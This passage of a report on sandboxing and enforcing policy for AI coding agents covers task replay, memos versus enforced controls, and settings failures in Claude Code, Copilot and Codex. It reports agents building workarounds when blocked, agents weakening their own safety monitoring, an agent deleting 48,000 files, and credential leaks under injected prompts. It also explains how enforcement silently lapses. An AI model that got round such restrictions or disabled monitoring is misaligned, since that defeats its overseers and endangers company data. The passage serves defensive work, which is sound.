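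Comparing the allowlist with the websites in each solution is quicker but much less accurate. The 36 reference solutions that needed the network used 30 outside domains, and the allowlist contained only nine of them. Yet the network limit by itself ruled out only one task, because most of the blocked files were available elsewhere. For example, agents that couldn't reach CRAN, the main site for R packages, could get the same packages from conda-forge, which was on the list.

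### Testing a policy on past work

A team can do the same with tasks it has already finished. The main difficulty is that a merged pull request contains the final code but not the commands that led to it. Applying the code and running the tests would miss any tools someone installed along the way. The team would need to take the commands from the logs of successful agent sessions, or ask the developer who did the work to write them down.

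1. Choose about 40 finished tasks, including rare jobs from the access inventory such as library upgrades. Restore the project to its state before each change.
2. Replay the commands with open access, on a disposable machine without real credentials. Repair or drop any task that no longer succeeds.
3. Replay them under the proposed policy and note the first step that fails in each task. Make sure that the tests ran and weren't skipped.
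4. Look for a permitted way to do each failed step, such as a preinstalled tool, a cached package or a different output folder. Then replay the task, because one failure can hide another.
5. Decide what to do about tasks that remain impossible. The team can change the policy, give the task its own profile or leave it to a developer.
6. Run the agent on some of the affected tasks with and without the policy, and compare its success, time and token use.

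Suppose the room-booking team moves its agent from an operating-system sandbox to a container and replays 40 tasks. Thirty work unchanged, eight have to be done another way and two are impossible. If the agent normally succeeds on 72% of tasks and its success rate on those eight falls by 16 points, as in Boundary-Bench, the overall rate drops by about 3 points. The two impossible tasks lower it by almost 4 more. Both need root to update the browser used in the tests, so the team can remove the larger loss by putting the new browser in the container image.

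The replay uses no model tokens, so the team can repeat it whenever the policy changes. The final comparison with an agent costs more and is much less certain. Liu and Han calculate that if two setups each attempt 45 tasks once, a real difference of about 13 points in success rate will go undetected half the time. Token use may be a better early warning, because a task that uses nearly three times as many tokens is easier to notice than a modest fall in the success rate.

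## Why written policy without enforcement tends to fail

Technical restrictions take work to set up, and they can make agents fail more often and cost more to run. A team might therefore prefer to write down its rules and trust people and agents to follow them. Whether this works depends partly on what the team means by "policy", a word people use for four different things.

### A memo, an instruction, a setting or a control

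Suppose the room-booking company decides that coding agents must never read its production passwords.

A manager could send a memo to staff. The memo works if developers read it, remember it and set up their agents accordingly.

A developer could put the rule in the agent's instructions, either in AGENTS.md or in the system prompt, which the harness sends to the model before the conversation begins. The rule works if the model follows it.

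An administrator could add the password folder to a list of blocked folders in a settings file. This works if the harness finds the file, can read it and applies it.

Finally, the operating system could block all of the agent's commands from opening the folder. This control is enforced, so it works regardless of what the developer remembers or the model outputs.

A settings file does nothing until a program acts on it. People often confuse the file with an enforced control because a harness may use the file to set up the control. Some settings are also weaker than they look. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, a reference for administrators of the company's Copilot coding tools, describes a list of blocked MCP servers. An administrator can identify a server by its name, but users choose those names, so GitHub recommends using the server's web address or start command when the administrator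 needs to be sure which server it is.

### The argument against relying on text

The argument that text alone won't hold has four premises:

1. Following a rule takes effort.
2. Breaking it has an immediate benefit, such as finishing a task sooner.
3. Breaches are hard to see.
4. An agent acts faster than anyone can check its work.

If all four are true, people and agents have reasons to break the rule, and nobody is likely to stop them in time. Suppose an agent has 20 opportunities a day to break a rule and follows it 99.5% of the time. If the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one breach over 20 working days is about 87%. That risk is acceptable for a rule about naming variables, but not for the rule about production passwords, where one breach could be a disaster.

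### Why people break security rules

Research on office workers supports the premises about effort and benefit. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the costs and benefits to themselves as well as to the company. Beautement and colleagues describe an employee's willingness to comply as a budget that every security task draws on. An employee who has used it up becomes much less willing to comply.

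A memo that tells developers to check every agent command carefully would use up this budget quickly. A sandbox uses less of it, because developers notice the sandbox only when it blocks something. But a badly configured sandbox could easily take more effort than following the memo.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse found a different reason for breaking rules in *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), which draws on 118 interviews at a multinational company. Some employees cared about security but couldn't follow the official rules and still do their jobs, so they invented their own precautions, usually without the security staff knowing. In such cases, people break a rule because they can't work otherwise, and a more strongly worded policy won't change that.

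Both studies are older than coding agents. They rely on interviews, so they are better evidence of why people break rules than of how often they do.

### The memos about OpenClaw

In early 2026, several companies banned OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate its user's computer. Much of its appeal was its lack of restrictions. "The only rule is that it has no rules," a security executive told Fortune (2026). Ignoring a ban therefore had an obvious and immediate benefit.

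Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, an excerpt from a Wired report, describes how three companies restricted OpenClaw. On 26 January, Jason Grad, who runs the internet-proxy company Massive, told its 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. An executive at Meta told a team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. At the software company Valere, an employee suggested OpenClaw on an internal channel on 29 January, and the president quickly replied that its use was strictly banned. The South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun also banned it, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026).

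None of the reports on these memos describes an employee who broke a ban, and Massive sent its message before anyone there had installed the agent, so the memos aren't examples of failure. The Meta executive's threat gave employees a strong reason to comply. But a threat works best when employees expect someone to notice a breach, and Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, worried that OpenClaw was "pretty good at cleaning up some of its actions".

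A week after the ban, Pistone let Valere's research team run OpenClaw on an employee's old computer to look for flaws and possible fixes. The researchers recommended limiting who could give it orders and putting a password on its control panel if it was connected to the internet. They also warned that users must "accept that the bot can be tricked". Pistone then gave a team 60 days to make it safe enough for business. If they couldn't, Valere would give up on it.

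Valere moved on from its ban because it wanted to use the tool and a ban can't make a tool safe to use, not because the ban had failed. The memo protected the company while the researchers worked out what technical limits the agent would need, which seems the right order.

### Whether anyone can see a breach and stop it

Some breaches leave almost no trace. Anthropic points out that if text from an outside tool persuades an agent to send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful request that the agent was authorised to make. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the model reads it, even though this slows the agent and misses some attacks.

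Still, a company can make breaches much easier to see if its harness records the developer's request next to the agent's commands, so that an investigator can at least compare the two. A log of the commands alone is much less useful. The third premise is therefore true of most companies that only send a memo, but less true of a company that also keeps good logs.

Logs don't help much when an agent acts faster than a developer can read them. The Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds was removing more than 400 a second. However, speed matters only when someone can't undo the action. A badly written function can wait for a reviewer because it does no harm until somebody merges it, but if an agent sends a password to a stranger's server, the company can only change the password by the time anyone reviews the log.

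### Why agents break written rules

When a rule makes a task harder or impossible, it conflicts with the developer's instruction to finish the task. The blocked agents in Boundary-Bench mostly built workarounds instead of stopping, and a rule that exists only as text doesn't block any of the ways an agent could break it.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise in February 2026, the user's own request broke the rule, and Claude leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

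Anthropic's defences inside the model detect actions that conflict with what the user wants, so they had nothing to catch. They work well against other attacks. In a public test of prompt injection, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5% or 6% when attackers could adapt their approach over 100 attempts. But we can infer little from these figures about how safe the model is when the user has pasted in a harmful instruction.

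The exercise used one prompt many times, so it shows that this attack was reliable, not that most attacks of this kind would work. It also did not compare runs with and without a written rule against sending credentials anywhere. Such a rule might well have helped, though not as reliably as blocking access to the file or the outside address.

After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read it. The researchers added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. In a company that uses many agents, even a memo warning about an attack may become input to a model.

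Agents can also misread instructions even when no attacker is involved. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

The best counterevidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs once a sentence in the request stated the permitted scope. Clear written instructions can evidently work very well when nobody is trying to defeat them. But 384 clean runs can't rule out a true failure rate of nearly 0.8%. That rate is acceptable for deciding which test results to delete, particularly if there is a backup, but not for protecting production passwords.

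### When a settings file isn't enforced

Even a policy written as a settings file rather than a memo can fail without anyone breaking a rule. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a tool that checks the managed settings for Copilot. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post by the software consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". An administrator who misplaced a comma could believe for months that every developer had a sandbox when the policy was not being enforced.

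Harnesses handle such mistakes differently, and a single harness may not treat them all the same way. The table lists some cases that Anthropic documents for Claude Code.

| Fault in the managed settings | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The file isn't valid JSON, the format that settings files use | Refuses to start |
| The file is missing | Starts without it |
| The operating system denies access to the file, and there is no other managed policy | Starts without it and records the failure |
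| The setting that turns on the sandbox has an invalid value | Treats the sandbox as on |
| An entry in the list of allowed domains is invalid | Drops that entry and keeps the others |
| An entry in the list of blocked domains is invalid | Drops that entry, and ignores the managed list of allowed domains until someone fixes it |
| The setting that forbids running without a sandbox has an invalid value | Drops the setting |

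Most of these choices are cautious. For example, if Claude Code can't read part of the block list, it also withholds the permissions that the administrator wrote alongside it. The last row is an exception because Anthropic didn't want one bad value to stop every session in a company. As a result, a bad value there could let commands run without a sandbox on a machine where the sandbox can't start.

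Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the sandbox settings could make Claude Code drop all of those settings except the ones about credentials. A company could therefore have the same settings file on every laptop but a sandbox policy only on those running a newer version.

#### A valid file that has no effect

A valid policy file can also have no effect because another policy takes priority over it. Suppose the room-booking company's security team puts a file on every laptop that stops Claude Code from reading the password folder. Later, another administrator uses Anthropic's web console to choose a default model for everyone. By default, Claude Code uses managed settings only from the highest-ranked source, with a few exceptions. The console outranks the file, so the password rule stops applying. No warning appears, though a developer who runs the /status command can see which source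 is in force. Administrators can avoid the problem by setting Claude Code to merge all the sources.

#### Places the policy doesn't reach

Some machines never receive the policy. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that a policy delivered as a file restricts only the machines that get the file. A new contractor's laptop might easily be left out.

A developer may also use an agent in several places. Claude Code's cloud sessions on Anthropic's servers don't read the settings file on the developer's laptop, so the company has to deliver the policy for those sessions another way. Convective notes a similar gap in the Copilot app, whose local sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines. GitHub (2026) tells administrators that any client outside their policy "is a gap". A company should therefore list every place where its developers run agents and the policy that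 applies there.

Whether a network rule is enforced can also depend on the operating system. On macOS and Linux, the sandbox in Copilot's command-line tool prevents programs from bypassing the proxy that checks network destinations. On Windows, according to GitHub, the sandbox doesn't force programs to use the proxy. Wiesen found the same weakness in the first network block for Codex. If a company writes one list of allowed hosts for all its laptops, the list is therefore only advisory on those running Windows.

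Finally, developers can change more than administrators may expect. Someone with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the managed file, so device-management software may need to restore it regularly. Even without those rights, developers can add their own entries to Claude Code's list of permitted commands unless the company locks the list. UpGuard's collection of settings files shows how broad such entries can be.

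### Checking that enforcement works

The only way to be sure that a restriction works is to try to break it. Davidovich and colleagues tested enforcement before every run of Boundary-Bench, using three kinds of automatic check. Direct checks attempted forbidden actions, such as contacting a blocked website. Adversarial checks attempted the same actions by less obvious routes, such as through a child process. Enablement checks confirmed that permitted work still succeeded.

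Teams easily forget enablement checks, which confirm that permitted actions still work. Without them, a team can mistake a broken sandbox for a working one, because a sandbox that blocks everything passes every check that only tests whether forbidden actions are blocked. A laptop with its Wi-Fi off would also pass a check that a website is blocked. Checks should therefore try the same request inside and outside the sandbox at the same time. If it fails only inside, the sandbox is probably the cause.

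If any check gave the wrong result, Davidovich and colleagues discarded the sandbox and started a new one, so the agent never ran with half a policy. The room-booking team could do something similar with a short script that runs inside the sandbox before each session:

1. Try to read a file of fake passwords in a blocked folder. The operating system should refuse.
2. Try to contact a test server that isn't on the allowlist. The connection should fail, while the same request from outside the sandbox should succeed.
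3. Repeat both attempts from a child process. They should fail again.
4. Write a file in the workspace, read a library from the package cache and run one quick backend test. All three should succeed.

If any check fails, the harness shouldn't start, and the developer should see which one failed. A message such as "the package cache is missing" saves the developer from hunting for a bug in the code. The checks should use fake passwords, because a check that used real ones would leak them if the sandbox had failed.

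The script should run after every update to the harness, because a rule that worked during setup can stop working later. Convective also advises starting a fresh session after each change and looking at the rules the agent has actually loaded. These checks catch ordinary mistakes, such as a missing file or a misspelt setting, which are probably more common than clever attacks. Passing them doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure, because a script tests only the routes its author thought of.

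#### Refusing to start

Some products can do part of the enforcement themselves. In Copilot, an administrator can turn on the sandbox with one setting and make it mandatory with another. If both are on and Copilot can't validate or enforce the policy, it blocks both the model and its tools, according to GitHub. Without the second setting, a computer that doesn't support the sandbox can sometimes ignore a policy from GitHub's servers.

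Refusing to start is safer, but then a small mistake in the policy interrupts everyone. If a faulty policy stops 40 developers for half an hour, the company loses 20 hours of work, and some developers may look for another tool. GitHub also lets administrators require a fresh copy of the policy whenever Copilot starts. A developer on a train without a connection then can't use Copilot in Visual Studio Code, even for work that needs no unusual access.

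A company can reduce this risk by trying each new policy on a few machines first, as GitHub recommends. It also makes sense to be strictest where a failure would do the most harm. For example, if the sandbox doesn't start, an agent that can reach customer data should stop, but one in a disposable virtual machine with made-up data could reasonably continue with a warning.

### What memos do well

The argument so far could suggest that memos are useless, but they have four real advantages.

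Written policies are quick to issue. Grad could warn all of Massive's employees in one night, in line with the company's policy to "mitigate first, investigate second". Building and testing a technical block would have taken longer, and employees might have installed OpenClaw in the meantime.

A memo can explain the reasons for a restriction. A developer who sees only an error message such as "permission denied" doesn't learn what the company is worried about, and may treat the restriction as a fault to work around. Knowing the reason also helps developers apply the rule to cases its author didn't foresee. OpenClaw, for instance, had three names in a few weeks. Grad's message called it Clawdbot, but any sensible employee would have realised that the warning still applied after the name changed. A technical block that looked for the old name might have missed the new one.

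Written policies also support discipline. It would be unfair to punish an employee for using a tool that nobody had forbidden. Unlike a sandbox, a clear rule with a clear consequence like the one at Meta lets a company act against someone who deliberately gets around a control.

Above all, written rules can cover judgements that no system rule can express. An operating system can block access to a folder, but it can't determine whether a client would object to an agent reading a particular design document, or whether an agent's change is good enough to merge. Similarly, AGENTS.md can usefully tell an agent to "prefer the simpler fix", but file permissions can't enforce that instruction.

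A company should enforce a rule if a computer can check it and a single breach could do lasting harm. A written policy may well be enough when the rule needs judgement or a reviewer can fix any breach. Many important rules need both a control to block the action and a memo to explain why.

### When enforcement drives people away

Enforcement can also backfire when it is too strict. If an approved agent can't install packages, run the tests or read the documentation, its users have a strong reason to switch to one that can. Managed settings for Claude Code, as Anthropic points out, don't apply to other tools. The developer might even use a personal laptop, where the company has neither restrictions nor logs. This is the shadow security that Kirlappos and colleagues described, and it can leave the company worse off than a milder restriction would have.

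Suppose every developer accepts a moderate sandbox that prevents 80% of leaks. A strict one would prevent 95% if everyone used it, but a quarter of the developers would abandon it for unapproved tools that prevent none. If all developers carry the same risk, the strict sandbox would prevent only about 71% of leaks overall.

This is a good objection to restrictions that stop people from working, but not to enforcement in general. A written ban can also drive people to unapproved tools, and it does less to stop them. It is better to offer an approved agent that works well and a quick way to request changes. GitHub (2026) lets a company give each team its own settings within central limits, and developers can propose a change, such as adding a package registry, by opening a pull request, as they would for code.

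Administrators should also find out what a restriction will break before they turn it on. One Copilot setting removes the sandbox's automatic access to development tools' settings and caches, which can contain registry passwords. GitHub warns that package downloads and builds may then fail unless someone separately grants access to the folders they need. A company with an access inventory can grant that access the same day, instead of learning which folders are needed from developers' complaints.

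### How OpenAI turned its policy into settings

In May 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its own staff use Codex. Its policy is roughly that Codex should work inside a bounded environment, with no friction for everyday low-risk actions and a review for riskier ones. A developer couldn't tell from this policy alone whether a particular command was allowed, so OpenAI translated it into settings, some of which appear in the table.

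| Aim | Setting | What a developer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Keep commands in the sandbox | Codex offers only the read-only and workspace-writing modes | Full access isn't available |
| Control where data goes | A proxy allows some domains and blocks others | An unfamiliar domain needs approval |
| Avoid live web pages | Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies | Some pages may be out of date |
| Keep use within company accounts | Codex accepts only logins to the company's ChatGPT workspace | A personal account doesn't work |
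| Leave routine work alone | Rules allow certain harmless commands outside the sandbox | Those commands run without a prompt |

OpenAI divides these settings among three kinds of file. Requirements files contain the settings that administrators control and users can't override, including the permitted sandbox modes and the network rules. Configuration files contain ordinary settings, such as turning on the automated reviewer for requests to leave the sandbox. Rules files contain the rules for particular commands. The requirements can reach a developer's machine from OpenAI's servers, through Apple's device management system, or as a local file. They apply in the desktop app, the command-line tool and the code editor, which closes one of the gaps GitHub warns about.

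OpenAI chose convenience in parts of its example configuration. Codex can write to the developer's whole development folder, not just the current project. This avoids prompts for people who work on several projects at once, but a mistaken command could damage all of them. Codex can also inspect services running on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and read their logs. These commands don't change anything, but logs sometimes contain private data, which the agent would then pass to the model.

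OpenAI's network rules explicitly block pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text, even though an unfamiliar domain would need approval anyway. The block is sensible because a tired developer might otherwise approve the site by mistake.

#### Logs that record the request

OpenAI's ordinary security software can report that a program started or a file changed, but not why. Codex's own logs also record the developer's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the connections the proxy allowed or refused. When the security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent reads these logs, tries to tell whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem, and passes its analysis to OpenAI's security team.

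Logging makes breaches easier to see, but the logs are sensitive. GitHub warns that recorded prompts and tool results can contain source code and the paths of files that hold secrets. Copilot can instead record only who used the agent and on which machine. Those records are safer to store, but they would have been little help in explaining the February exercise at Anthropic, where the prompt was the most important evidence.

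#### Adjusting the policy as it spreads

OpenAI keeps a common baseline and tests different configurations on particular teams, groups of users or environments. It also uses the logs to find out how often the network rules block or interrupt people and where the settings still need work. A rule that blocks one team forty times a day is probably wrong for that team, and OpenAI can see this in the logs before the developers give up on the tool.

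OpenAI gives no figures for incidents prevented or for developers' time, so its account is better evidence that a large company can work this way than that the policy is effective. Even when the sandbox is required, people can make exceptions to it, such as the broad rules for Python that Trębacz and colleagues found at OpenAI.

The room-booking company could do the same on a much smaller scale. On the first day, a manager sends a memo barring agents from production passwords and explaining why. In the same week, two volunteers install the managed settings and the startup checks on their laptops, then work normally for a fortnight. The team reads the log of refused actions, adds whatever the inventory missed and gives the settings to everyone else. The manager then updates the memo with the name of the person who can approve an exception and a promise to answer within a day.
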